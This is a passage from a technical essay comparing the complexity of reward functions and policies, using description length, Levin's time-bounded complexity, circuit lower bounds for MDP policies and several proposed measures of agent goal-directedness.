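By the bounds above, the alien's policy is still complex, because it has to cover all the situations in which the universe is out of his reach and his other values decide what he does. The outcome covers only the one future that actually happens. The same is true on a small scale in the walled grid, where "the robot is at the goal" takes 13 bits however complicated the route.

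Dai also says that simple values needn't lead to simple outcomes, and the discussion of his essay focused on this. One reader objected that filling the universe with anything would require interstellar travel, nuclear fusion and other complex things. Another replied with a version of the first bound. A program can check every possible outcome and pick the one with the highest utility, so the best outcome is at most as complex as the utility function and the set of possible outcomes together, plus a constant. The engineering would be hard, but that doesn't make the outcome's shortest description long. For example, the known proofs of the four-colour theorem are very long, but a short program that searches through all proofs will eventually print one.

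The reply had to be corrected in the same way as the bound for policies. "Find a root of sin(x)" is a simple problem, but it has infinitely many solutions, and most are enormous multiples of π with no short description. The participants settled on a weaker claim, that no simple problem has only complex solutions. A particular galaxy-conquering civilisation could still take many bits to describe, and those bits would come from the galaxy, just as the extra bits in the robot's policy come from the walls.

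## When computing time is counted

Description length doesn't count the time spent planning, but real agents have to choose their moves in a reasonable time. When a measure of complexity includes running time, some policies are far more complex than the reward functions behind them. How much more complex depends on how the measure counts time.

### A chess player in three sizes

In an online discussion of goal-directed agents, a commenter illustrated the problem with made-up figures for chess. A program that computes the reward by testing for checkmate takes 100 bytes. A program that trains a player in the manner of AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself, takes 50,000 bytes. The trained player is a neural network with a billion parameters that takes a billion bytes to store. The commenter asked which of the three numbers is the complexity of the player.

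Under shortest-program length, the network's policy takes at most about 50,000 bytes. A program can spend a year training the network and then use it to pick a move, and this counts as a description of the policy provided any random numbers come from a fixed formula. Perfect play may take an even shorter program. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, point out that infinite computing power would make chess trivial, because a program could search the whole game tree. Such a program needs little besides the rules and the checkmate test. The commenter accepted this but had meant the algorithm that runs while the agent acts, which is the billion-byte network because the training isn't repeated before each move.

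*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) raises the same puzzle about the real AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned without any human games, using only the game's rules and a training algorithm, both simple to describe. Its weights seem to hold a great deal of information, yet a deterministic program can't meaningfully increase Kolmogorov complexity. The paper instead measures information for an observer with limited computing power. Its measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that a model extracts from data into its weights.

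### Levin's measure and hard limits

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed adding the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

Kt(x) = min { length of q + log₂ t : U(q) = x within t steps }.

Doubling the running time costs as much as making the program one bit longer, so 10^15 steps of planning add only about 50 bits.

The alternative is to set a limit of t steps beforehand and use the length of the shortest program that finishes within it, a measure written K^t. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) defines both K^t and Levin's measure. *On the existence of strong proof complexity generators* (2022) lists not having to choose a limit as an advantage of Levin's measure. The choice matters a lot because a program that needs even one step more than the limit is excluded, however short it is.

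To apply both measures to the chess player, suppose that training takes 10^15 steps, the finished network needs 10^10 steps to choose a move, and the checkmate test needs 1,000 steps. These numbers, like the commenter's, are invented.

| | Checkmate test | Training program | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 800 bits | 400,000 bits | 8 billion bits |
| Steps to an answer | 1,000 | 10^15 | 10^10 |
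| Length plus log₂ of steps | about 810 | about 400,050 | about 8,000,000,033 |
| Length under a limit of 10^12 steps | 800 | not allowed | 8 billion |

Under Levin's measure, the training program is still by far the simpler description of the player, and it makes the player about 500 times as complex as the reward. A limit of 10^12 steps per move rules out the training program and leaves the network, which is ten million times as long as the reward. The ten-million figure is only an upper bound, because a much shorter program that picks the same moves within the limit may exist.

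Some kinds of planning are still complex by Levin's measure. On the open grid, the routine used to get the bound for shortest programs tries all 4^10,000 policies. Its running time adds at least 20,000 bits, exactly the length of the lookup table, so the routine has no advantage over the table.

A planner on a grid can avoid brute force by working outward from the goal. It marks the neighbouring cells with their distance from the goal, then marks the neighbours of those cells, and so on until every reachable cell has a number. The robot then always moves to a cell with a lower number. With 10,000 cells and four neighbours each, the marking takes about 40,000 checks, which add about 15 bits. For someone who has the wall map, the policy on the walled grid then takes about 29 bits plus a constant, including 13.3 for the goal. It also meets any reasonable time limit, so there is no gap like the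 one in chess.

### Preparing a policy and choosing a move

An agent can plan once in advance or plan again before every move. The robot on the walled grid could store all the distances, which takes memory, or recompute them from the map before each move, which takes 40,000 checks. In chess, the network is trained in advance and then run for each move.

Levin's measure, Kt(x), was designed for programs that write out the whole of x. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) notes that Kt(x) is at least the logarithm of the length of x, because a program needs at least one step per symbol. For the 20,000-bit lookup table, this minimum is about 14 bits. But if a state has 100 bits, there are about 10^30 states, too many to write out a table for the policy or the reward. It is then more useful to measure the computation needed for a single move.

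The measure KT is the smallest possible sum of the length of a description and the time needed to answer one query about the object, such as which move the policy makes in a given state. The time is added in full, rather than as a logarithm. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) restates a theorem that ties KT to circuit size. A circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that computes an answer from the bits of the input, and its size is roughly the number of gates. The theorem bounds KT plus the number of input bits by a polynomial in the size of the smallest circuit, and vice versa. The sum of length and time would be about 10^15 for the chess training program and about 1.8 × 10^10 for the trained network, so the network is the simpler description by this measure.

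Circuit size leaves out preparation altogether. A small circuit for a policy may exist even if finding it would take centuries.

Counting computing time as part of complexity affects the two bounds between rewards and policies differently. The contrived reward is still hardly more complex than the policy, so the simplest reward that yields a policy is never much more complex than the policy. The bound in the other direction can now fail, because it relied on ignoring the time spent planning. If it does fail for some policies, that gives some support to the belief that rewards are simpler.

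### Policies that no small circuit can compute

In 2002, Allender, Arora and colleagues proved in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* that some environments with compact descriptions have no compact optimal policy, under an assumption that most complexity theorists accept. Earlier work had shown that optimal policies in such environments can be hard to find, but a policy that is hard to find may still be short. For example, if a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match, the colouring has a short description, although finding it may take a very long time.

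A state in their environments consists of n bits, so there are 2^n states. The rules stay short because each bit of the next state depends only on the action and a few bits of the current state. Researchers call such environments factored.

The construction uses a game between two players, Arthur and Merlin. Merlin has unlimited computing power and tries to convince Arthur of some claim. Arthur can toss coins but has limited time. For example, if Merlin claims that a graph has a three-colouring, Arthur might pick an edge at random, ask for the colours of its two ends, and check that they differ and agree with Merlin's earlier answers. A well-known theorem shows that games of this kind, with enough rounds, can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

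Allender and colleagues turn the game into an environment:

1. The state is the complete content of Arthur's memory at one moment.
2. On Merlin's turns, the agent's action, 0 or 1, is the next bit of Merlin's answer.
3. On the other turns the action has no effect, and Arthur tosses a coin or carries out the next step of his calculation.
4. The agent receives a reward only if Arthur is convinced at the end. A single bit of the state records this, so the reward is just a constant times that bit.

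The best possible expected reward is then the probability that a perfect Merlin convinces Arthur, and a good policy is a good Merlin.

Suppose that a small circuit computed a policy earning at least a fraction 1/a of the optimum. One could then test a claim by simulating Arthur, using the circuit to choose Merlin's moves, and repeating the game a times. Arthur would accept at least once with a probability of about 63% or more if the claim is true, and would almost certainly never accept if it is false. The whole test fits into a small circuit, so the problem of deciding such claims would have small circuits too.

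The theorem follows from choosing a problem in PSPACE that has no polynomial-size circuits. If such a problem exists, then there is a family of these environments such that, for any polynomials s(n) and a(n), and for infinitely many n, no circuit of size s(n) computes a policy earning more than 1/a(n) of the optimum. The existence of such a problem is unproved, but assuming it is weaker than the common assumption that some problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check, have no polynomial-size circuits. Liberatore (2004), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, also shows that some environments have no policies of polynomial size unless the "polynomial hierarchy" of complexity classes collapses, which few researchers expect.

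The bound for shortest programs implies that these optimal policies have very short descriptions. A program needs only Arthur's rules, the size n, the one-bit reward and a planning routine, about log₂ n bits plus a constant. The difficulty is entirely in the running time. Even Levin's measure gives the policies fairly low complexity, because it counts only the logarithm of running time. Searching every continuation of the game takes exponential time, and the logarithm of that is only a polynomial in n. The policies become highly complex only under a measure that sets a hard limit on running time or counts it in full.

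### A formula to satisfy

*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) gives a more concrete environment. The state contains a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables and n clauses, such as "u₁ or u₂ or not u₅". On the first move the agent can give up, which earns 0.5 at the end. Otherwise it sets the variables one by one and earns 1 if every clause is true and 0 if not. The right first move therefore depends on whether the formula can be satisfied.

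Checking one assignment takes a single pass through the clauses, but 100 variables have about 10^30 assignments, and no known method avoids an enormous search in the worst cases. Feng and Zhong prove that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute the reward and the rules of the environment, but that computing the optimal first move is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP. They extend the construction from satisfiability to every NP-complete problem.

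NP-completeness by itself doesn't show that the policy needs a large circuit. Feng and Zhong also prove that if TC⁰ ≠ NP, no neural network with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width and limited numerical precision can represent the optimal policy, although such a network can represent the reward. TC⁰ is the class of problems that constant-depth circuits with majority-vote gates can solve. The assumption that TC⁰ ≠ NP is unproved but very safe, since it would follow from P ≠ NP.

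A hard problem can still have an optimal policy that is easy to compute, however. In another of their environments, the state holds a Boolean circuit whose gate values are unknown at first. The agent picks gates to evaluate and earns a reward when the output gate is 1. Constant-depth circuits can compute both the reward and the optimal policy. Roughly, the agent can work through the gates without knowing what the output will be. Only predicting the total reward is hard, because that requires evaluating the whole circuit.

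*On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) gives an even simpler example of this difference. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips two of them, and the reward is 1 when all bits are 0. From 0110 the agent can reach the reward in one move, but from 0111 it never can, because the number of 1s stays odd. Computing the total reward to expect therefore requires telling whether the number of 1s is odd or even, and it has been proven, without relying on any unproven assumption, that constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can't do this. The policy is still easy to compute, because the agent only has to flip two of the remaining 1s. So a proof that total rewards are hard to compute is not evidence that policies are hard to compute.

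### Reading a distant digit

Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a gap for policies without any unproved assumption. Their state is a number s between 0 and 1, and there are two actions:

f(s, 0) = 2s mod 1,  f(s, 1) = 2s + 2^(−H) mod 1,

where H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent has to care about. The reward is 1 if s is at least ½ and 0 otherwise, with a small deduction for choosing action 1.

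In binary, doubling a number moves all its digits one place to the left, and "mod 1" drops the digit that passes the point. The reward depends on the first digit after the point. Apart from carries, action 1 differs from action 0 only in flipping the digit that lands in place H, which reaches the front H − 1 moves later. To collect as many 1s as possible, the agent should flip that digit when it is 0. Dong and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is to choose action 1 if digit H + 1 of s is 0, and action 0 otherwise.

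The policy switches back and forth 2^(H+1) times as s varies, while the graph of the rules for each action has at most three straight pieces. The policy has 32 pieces for H = 4 and about 2.5 × 10^30 for γ = 0.99, where H is 100. By the theorem, any piecewise linear policy that earns at least 92% of the optimum needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. A neural network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can't produce that many.

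Yet the policy fits on one line: read digit H + 1 of s and choose the opposite. A circuit that receives the digits of s needs only one NOT gate to do this. The gap exists only for shallow networks that receive s as one real number, so it depends on how the policy is represented, as does the contrast between a reward formula and a lookup table. Enough planning also removes the gap. Dong and colleagues show that an agent that looks k steps ahead and then uses an estimate of the remaining reward can act optimally with an estimate of only 2^(H−k+1) pieces, so each extra step of planning halves the number of pieces needed.

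### Constructed environments and ordinary ones

All these results prove only that some simple rewards have hard policies, in families of environments that grow without limit. They don't apply to chess on its ordinary board, which is a single finite game, and they don't show how common hard policies are. Whether a randomly drawn environment would have the gap that Zhu and colleagues found is, they say, an open problem.

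Dong and colleagues tested how often simple rules lead to complex optimal policies by generating environments at random. Each environment had a one-dimensional state, ran for ten steps and followed rules with at most four pieces. Of 1,000 environments from their plainest method, 8.6% had optimal policies with more than 100 pieces. A second method, designed to make the rules fluctuate more, produced optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7% of environments. So complex policies can arise without a hand-made example, but they were uncommon under the plainest method. In one random environment, whose optimal policy had 765 pieces, a standard learning algorithm failed to find a near-optimal policy even with 16,384 hidden neurons and a million practice runs. Adding three steps of lookahead brought its performance close to optimal.

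They also looked for the effect in more realistic tasks, including a simulated humanoid and a robot hand that turns a cube. They found no case there where a large enough network couldn't match the best known performance.

Feng and Zhong report some evidence in the other direction. They trained agents in four simulated bodies, including a humanoid and a four-legged "ant", and then fitted new networks of various sizes to the reward, the rules, the policy and the expected total reward. In every setting, the error was larger for the policy than for the reward. But the policy they fitted was the output of a trained neural network, so a network of the same design could have represented it exactly. The errors show that the policy was harder to learn from limited data with a limited network, but they don't show that it had no compact form.

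Whether planning takes little computing time depends largely on how many states there are. Leike and Hutter cite the classical result that planning in an ordinary Markov decision process is P-complete, which means that the work grows only polynomially with the size of an environment described by listing all its states. The grids, with 10,000 cells, are of this kind. Planning is hard in environments like chess, where short rules generate exponentially many states. It is therefore more plausible that rewards are simpler than policies for an agent in a large, structured world than for a robot in a small warehouse.

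### Policies that are almost as good

An agent can do well without the optimal policy, and a slightly worse one can be much simpler. In Feng and Zhong's formula environment, the one-line policy of always giving up earns 0.5 every time, which is at least half of the optimum. In the environment with the distant digit, always choosing action 0 earns about 74% of the optimum when H is 100, because half of the digits are 1s. The exponential growth is proven only for policies that earn 92% or more.

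Accepting a less-than-optimal policy doesn't always make the problem easier. In the Arthur and Merlin environments, small circuits can't compute a policy that achieves even a tiny fraction of the optimum, and under a stronger assumption Allender and colleagues extend this to exponentially small fractions. In more general environments, where the rules may be any program and the next state can depend on the entire past, Leike and Hutter prove that no algorithm can find even a near-optimal policy in every case.

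The simpler policies matter more for inferring rewards from behaviour, because an agent with limited time that faces a hard formula will follow some shortcut. Its behaviour then depends on both the shortcut and the reward. If the agent gives up on a formula that has a solution, an observer who assumes optimal play will conclude that it prefers giving up.

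## Measuring how well a simple reward explains behaviour

When computing time counts toward complexity, an agent with a simple reward may need a far more complex policy. Several researchers have tried to use this gap to test whether an agent has a goal and, if so, what it is. A short reward that explains a long policy is a good candidate for the agent's goal. Such a test would also help people who believe that rewards are simpler than policies, because they need an independent way to tell which agents are goal-directed.

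### Goals as short descriptions

In a 2020 post, *Goals and short descriptions*, Michele Campolo proposed that a goal is a short description of behaviour that stays short as the environment grows. The example is a maze where the exit has a reward of 1 and every other square has the same small negative reward. The rule for assigning these rewards depends only on whether a square is the exit, so it works unchanged in a maze of any size. A lookup table gets longer with every new square, as does a table of rewards that differ from square to square without a pattern, so Campolo sees no goal in either.

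Description length doesn't measure how hard an agent pursues its goal. Campolo compares an optimal agent with one that usually follows the same policy but sometimes stops to wait for human instructions, and both have nearly the same short description.

Shah objected that the policy "always take action A" also has an extremely short description, although he wouldn't call it goal-directed. Campolo agreed, because this agent, like the one that always goes north, does nothing to keep its path clear. Another commenter suggested requiring goals to be about the outside world, not just the agent's own output. This would exclude Shah's example, but other policies raise the same problem. Given the environment, a policy and the simplest reward that yields it have the same description length, up to a constant. Any policy with a short program can therefore also be produced by a short reward, so it passes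 Campolo's test.

### Kosoy's measure

Kosoy looks for policies that are much more complex than the goals behind them. Because description length alone allows no large gap when the agent's beliefs and goal are computable, she also charges for computation. In her model, a program first writes a circuit, and the agent then uses the circuit to choose every move and update its memory. This has five costs:

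1. the length of the program, ℓ
2. the size of the circuit, t₁, which stands for the computing time per move
3. the space needed per move, s₁, which is the circuit's depth or the logarithm of the number of memory states, whichever is larger
4. the time the program takes to write the circuit, t₂
5. the space the program needs while doing so, s₂

For a neural network, the second and third are the costs of running it, and the last two are the costs of training it. The combined complexity is

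C = ℓ + a·log₂ t₁ + b·s₁ + c·log₂ t₂ + d·s₂,

where a, b, c and d are prices that the user of the measure can choose. Time enters as a logarithm, as in Levin's measure.

As in Kosoy's bound on description length, the agent has a utility function U and a prior ζ over environments. A policy π has goal-directedness of at least g if there are some U and ζ for which

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g

holds for every policy π′ that earns at least as much expected utility as π. Here ζ₀ is a standard simplicity prior with weights 2^(−C), and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far one distribution is from another. It serves as the complexity of the agent's prior. In words, every policy that does at least as well as π must be more complex than the goal and the prior together, by at least g.

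Comparing π with every policy that does equally well prevents irrelevant detail from raising the score. On the open grid, the policy of a robot that breaks ties in a fixed random pattern takes about 9,800 bits to describe. But the policy that breaks every tie by the same rule reaches the goal just as fast and is much shorter, so the random pattern does not raise the score.

For the invented chess player, suppose both time penalties are 1 and there is no penalty for space. The training program then comes to about 400,080 bits, and the checkmate test to about 810. With checkmate as the goal, g is at most about 399,000, and may be much lower, because a simpler program might play as well. If the penalty for training space were 1 per bit, storing the network would add 8 billion bits to the program's total. So the score depends heavily on the penalties, which Kosoy leaves open.

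A robot that plans its way across the walled grid scores close to zero if the map counts in full as part of the prior. Its policy needs the goal, the map and about 15 bits for planning time, but the goal and the map appear on both sides of the inequality and cancel. The robot clearly has a goal, but the goal is too easy to pursue to earn a high score. A low score therefore doesn't show that an agent has no goal, so Kosoy calls g "goal-directed intelligence".

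The penalty for the prior can also fail to stop a random policy from getting a high score. Suppose π is a long random policy, and an environment gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the agent follows π and 0 after the agent first departs from it. A prior that gives this environment a weight of 99% and ζ₀ the remaining 1% has a divergence of at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, however long π is. If distant rewards count enough, any policy that does as well must copy π for a long time, so π gets a high score.

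A later version of Kosoy's formula, which Xu and Rivera (2024) set out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoids this. It subtracts K(U, N) from the description length of the policy, where N is the programming language that defines the prior. Hiding π in the language then lowers the result by as many bits as π contains.

### The cost of wrapping a policy in a reward

Any policy is optimal for some contrived reward, so a definition of goal-directedness that allowed every reward would count every policy as goal-directed. Under Kosoy's measure, such a reward explains nothing because it contains the whole policy. C(U) ≈ C(π), so g is about zero.

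A commenter objected that the wrapper adds so little length that almost any policy would count as optimising a reward. The commenter argued that any trick for shortening the reward would also shorten the policy, so C(π) could never be much greater than C(U). Kosoy replied that this is true of the contrived reward but not of all rewards. In her view, a reward explains a policy well only if it is much shorter than the policy, so C(U) − C(π) should be "substantially negative", and a value near zero is very large.

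The environments that Allender and colleagues built from Arthur-Merlin games support her reply. If we count time but not space, the complexity of the rules and the reward in these environments is at most a fixed multiple of log n. Under the assumption behind their theorem, whatever multiple of log n we choose, the logarithm of the circuit size of any good policy exceeds it for infinitely many n. The gap in complexity between the policy and its reward can therefore be arbitrarily large.

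### Goals that no program can pursue perfectly

Kosoy at first thought that her definition needed to penalize computation. She later found that description length alone is enough, because an agent's beliefs can be uncomputable. For example, the Solomonoff prior, the simplicity prior over all computable environments, is itself uncomputable. With such a prior, "the best policy for this utility function and this prior" is not a program, so the usual bound on the policy's length no longer applies. If no computable policy does as well as π, then g is infinite, and Kosoy calls π perfectly goal-directed.

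The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a universal simplicity prior. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is uncomputable, whichever universal machine defines the prior. The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some program computes AIXI's policy.
2. Build an environment that pays 0 as long as the agent does what this program would do, and 1 on every step from its first departure onwards.
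3. This environment is computable, so AIXI's prior gives it some weight w above zero.
4. If AIXI follows the program in this environment, it learns to predict that it will keep earning 0. The value it expects eventually drops below w.
5. Departing from the program would be worth at least w, so an optimal agent would depart. This contradicts the first step.

Kosoy considers it an advantage that g changes only by a constant from one machine to another, whereas Legg and Hutter's older measure of intelligence, which AIXI maximises, can change radically. She says that on some machines AIXI becomes computable or "really stupid", for example repeating one action forever because it believes that anything else leads to an inescapable hell. The theorem rules out the computable case. AIXI may repeat an action for a very long time, but for every computable rule there is some environment in which it eventually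 breaks the rule.

Actual machines run programs, so none can be perfectly goal-directed in this sense. A machine whose policy can be described in n bits can score at most n.

### Would an intelligent agent have only one goal?

A high score means that some goal explains the policy well, but another goal might explain it equally well. Kosoy conjectures that this doesn't happen with intelligent agents. Suppose a policy scores at least g under two explanations, each consisting of a utility function and a prior. Under the conjecture, if g is high enough, the best policy for the second explanation is also nearly the best for the first. Kosoy presents the conjecture as opposing Armstrong's thesis that behaviour alone doesn't reveal preferences. She later wrote that her formal statement is probably false, although another version might work.

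Someone in the same discussion objected that even a true version wouldn't identify the utility function, because two different functions can have the same optimal policy. Kosoy replied that she doesn't necessarily want to find the function, only to produce behaviour that serves it. If the observed agent is already optimal, copying it is enough. She hopes for results about agents with limited computing power, from which a more powerful machine could learn to pursue the same goal better.

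This is a reasonable aim, but the prior has to cover the situations in which the machine will act. Otherwise the machine could settle on a reward like the warehouse one with the 99-point bonus, which was harmless until a shelf blocked the special cell.

Intelligence and consistent goals also may not go together. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog (2026) describes a 2023 survey by Sohl-Dickstein in which experts ranked people, animals, organisations and machine learning models by intelligence and by coherence. The entities they considered smarter also seemed less coherent to them. These rankings are only impressions, and coherence isn't the same as g. Anthropic's researchers have since tried to measure whether the failures of frontier models look like the pursuit of a consistent goal or like a "hot mess".

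### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses probabilities to compare two ways of explaining a system. A "device" maps inputs directly to outputs, while an "agent" optimises a function. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that picks moves for the Go program AlphaGo looks more like an agent, because the goal "win at Go" is much shorter to state than the huge list of numbers that describes the network as a device.

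They tested this on an object moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device detects only which of six kinds of cell is in front of it and stores which of four moves it made last. That makes 24 contexts and 4^24 possible rules, so naming a rule takes 48 bits. An agent tries to reach one of the balloons, and naming the balloon takes only 2 bits. However, the device's score depends only on the contexts that come up along the path, so a repetitive path can still favour the device.

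The agent's planner is ε-greedy, making an optimal move with probability 1 − ε and a wrong one otherwise. Orseau and colleagues average over all values of ε and assume the agent knows the map. They start with equal odds for the two explanations and update on the path. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the path's probability, so lower is better, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

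| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turning whenever a wall is in front | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Changing to another balloon partway | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The straight path favours the agent by more than 900 to 1. The slow trip to the blue balloon favours it even more strongly, because the balloon is hard to reach by accident. For the path with a change of target, Orseau and colleagues used a model in which agents occasionally switch goals. Without switching, the agent's score would have been 92.14, and the device would have been favoured. Even with switching, the new target became clear only once the object had entered the middle corridor.

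The method only compares its two explanations, so it can favour one even when both are poor. For the random moves, it gives a 92% probability that the object is a device, but assigning probability 1/4 to each move would have scored 138.6, better than either explanation.

The results also depend on how limited the devices are. If the devices include every computable rule, weighted by 2^(−length), some of them are programs that run the planner on a reward. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing an agent as a device then takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, the length of the code that runs the planner. The odds in favour of an agent therefore have a fixed upper limit, however long one watches.

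Penalising devices for running time weakens this effect but may make everything look like an agent, because the agent model isn't penalised for computing its optimal moves. Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty for each bit of the reward, with a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). They offer this only as an example, and the comparison between agents and devices will depend on the size of the penalty per bit.

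### Random rewards and random policies

Xu and Rivera avoid program length and ask how often a random reward would produce the policy. They compare three ways of generating a policy:

- Pick a policy uniformly at random.
- Give every transition a random reward between −1 and 1, then take an optimal policy.
- Give random rewards to only some of the transitions and nearly zero to the rest, then take an optimal policy.

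The goal-directedness G of a policy is the ratio of its probability under one method to its probability under another, such as

G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random policies).

With 10 states and four actions, there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 policies. If a policy is optimal for one in a thousand random rewards, its G is about 1,049. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (2024), a post from the same fellowship programme, had introduced this idea as a measure of "coherence".

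A contrived reward can't raise G much by itself, because it is only one of the many rewards that count. The method uses sparse rewards as a proxy for simple ones, but a reward can be short to describe without being sparse, such as a reward of 1 on every second square of a chessboard pattern. The method also assumes an optimal or nearly optimal planner, so it treats any systematic mistake as evidence about the reward.

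Calculating G exactly would require going through too many rewards. Xu and Rivera instead train a classifier to predict which method produced a policy. If the two methods are equally common in the training data and the classifier assigns probability q to the first, then G = q / (1 − q).

Their first test used 10,000 random environments with 10 states, four actions and a way to stay put in every state. Half of the policies were optimal for some reward, and half were random. The most useful clue for telling the two apart was whether the policy stayed put, followed by the number of states it could reach from those it visited. Policies made from rewards stayed put less often and could reach more states. Adding further clues improved accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04. A classifier using these clues failed to distinguish sparse from dense rewards.

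The environments also needed some structure. When Xu and Rivera randomised the transition probabilities and drew 10,000 reward functions, the most common optimal policy appeared only one to three times. Optimal policies were then spread almost evenly over all policies, so they were hard to distinguish from random ones. This resembles the theorem by Harwood and colleagues that every policy is equally likely to be optimal for a fixed reward in a random environment.

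The second test used Taxi, a standard task with 500 states and six actions in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drops them off. Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on rewards in 1% of the states and 50 on rewards in all of them. They trained 40 classifiers to tell the two groups apart, with a test loss below 0.2. The classifiers did much worse on new kinds of policies. They rated policies trained on the task's real, fairly sparse reward as if they had been trained on dense rewards. Xu and Rivera suspect this is because a taxi can deliver its passenger only once, while the policies in the training data could collect the same reward repeatedly by going in circles.

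Another check failed more clearly. Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 moves in the taxi policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, which should have made it less goal-directed. The classifiers' ratings stayed about the same, and swapping moves without changing where the taxi stood still didn't change them either. Xu and Rivera take this as strong evidence that the classifiers were measuring something other than goal-directedness, such as how often a policy stays put.

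In the third test, they fine-tuned a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, on maths problems. One version learned from every token (a word or piece of a word) in each text, which is dense feedback, and others learned from only one or ten random tokens, which is sparse feedback. A classifier using the models' internal activity correctly ordered new models, trained on a different set of maths problems, from sparse to dense. Its accuracy was more than 70% for the dense version. It also classified a model trained on human preferences by another method as sparse, with an accuracy of about 66%. This shows that the amount of feedback in training leaves detectable traces, but not that models trained with sparse feedback pursue simpler goals.

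### Measuring pursuit of a known goal

Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly moved away from description length. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which behaviour is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming the agent optimises a given utility function. If the goal is cheese, a mouse in a maze scores zero if it moves at random, and the maximum if it always makes the only optimal move.

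Rajcic and Søgaard object that one can always add detail to a goal. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and the same match can fit both. Counting bits would favour the first goal because it is shorter, but couldn't rule out the second. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any score only shows how well a particular model fits the system. They extend this criticism to Xu and Rivera's classifiers, which also can't tell which of two similar goals a system has.

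*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates willingness from ability. It gives a model a task, such as building a tower of blocks, and compares the model's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities. A score of 1 means the model does its best, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A model that is bad at measuring blocks can still score 1. This partly solves the problem of imperfect planners, but only because the researchers choose the goal and test the relevant abilities separately. An observer who has to infer the goal from behaviour doesn't know the goal in advance and doesn't have those test results.

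*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares a language model's moves on grids with the optimal policy for reaching a known goal. The share of optimal moves falls as grids get larger and obstacles get denser. It also varies with distance from the goal, mainly on the larger grids. An ε-greedy planner, by contrast, makes mistakes at the same rate everywhere. An observer who estimated ε on small, open grids would therefore expect too few mistakes on large, crowded ones, and might take the model's extra mistakes there as evidence of a different goal.

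## Do simpler rewards need fewer demonstrations?

People who believe that rewards are simpler than policies often expect that inferring a reward takes fewer demonstrations than learning a policy. Learning theory partly supports this, because a learner needs fewer examples when it has fewer candidate policies to choose from, and short rewards produce relatively few policies. But a learner can also limit its candidates without using rewards, and it may predict an agent's actions very well without knowing the agent's reward.

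### Counting the candidates

Suppose a learner has a finite set H of candidate policies, one of which is the agent's. It sees the agent's move in m states drawn independently at random, then picks any candidate that agrees with all m examples. A candidate's error is the probability that it gets the move wrong in a new state drawn the same way. To keep the error at or below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

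m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. The proof is short. A candidate with an error above ε agrees with one random example with a probability below 1 − ε, and with all m examples with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such candidates, so the chance that any of them survives is below |H|·e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

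The link to simplicity goes back to *Occam's razor* (1987), in which Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth showed that any method that quickly finds a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with the data learns efficiently. At most 2^n policies have programs of n bits or fewer, so each extra bit raises the bound by (ln 2)/ε examples, or about seven when ε is 0.1.

Suppose the learner knows the agent on the open grid heads for some goal cell and breaks ties by the fixed rule. There are then 10,000 candidate policies, one per goal. For an error of 0.1 and a confidence of 95%, the bound is (9.21 + 3.00)/0.1, or about 123 examples. If the policy could be any lookup table, there would be 4^10,000 candidates and the bound would be about 138,660 examples.

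The larger figure exceeds the number of cells because the bound has to hold for any distribution of states and any consistent learner. If every cell is equally likely, about 23,000 examples show the agent's move in 90% of cells. But the gap between the two cases is real. In *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, Li, Tromp and Vitányi quote a lower bound that applies to every learner. Even if the agent only ever chose between two moves, a learner that knew nothing else about the policy would need more than 3,100 examples under the least favourable distribution.

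### Where the saving comes from

The same 123 examples are enough for a learner that never represents a reward, as long as it has a list of the 10,000 policies or the short program that generates them from the goal's position. Given the environment, a policy and the shortest reward that yields it have the same description length up to a constant, so limiting the length of policies rules out about as many candidates as limiting the length of rewards.

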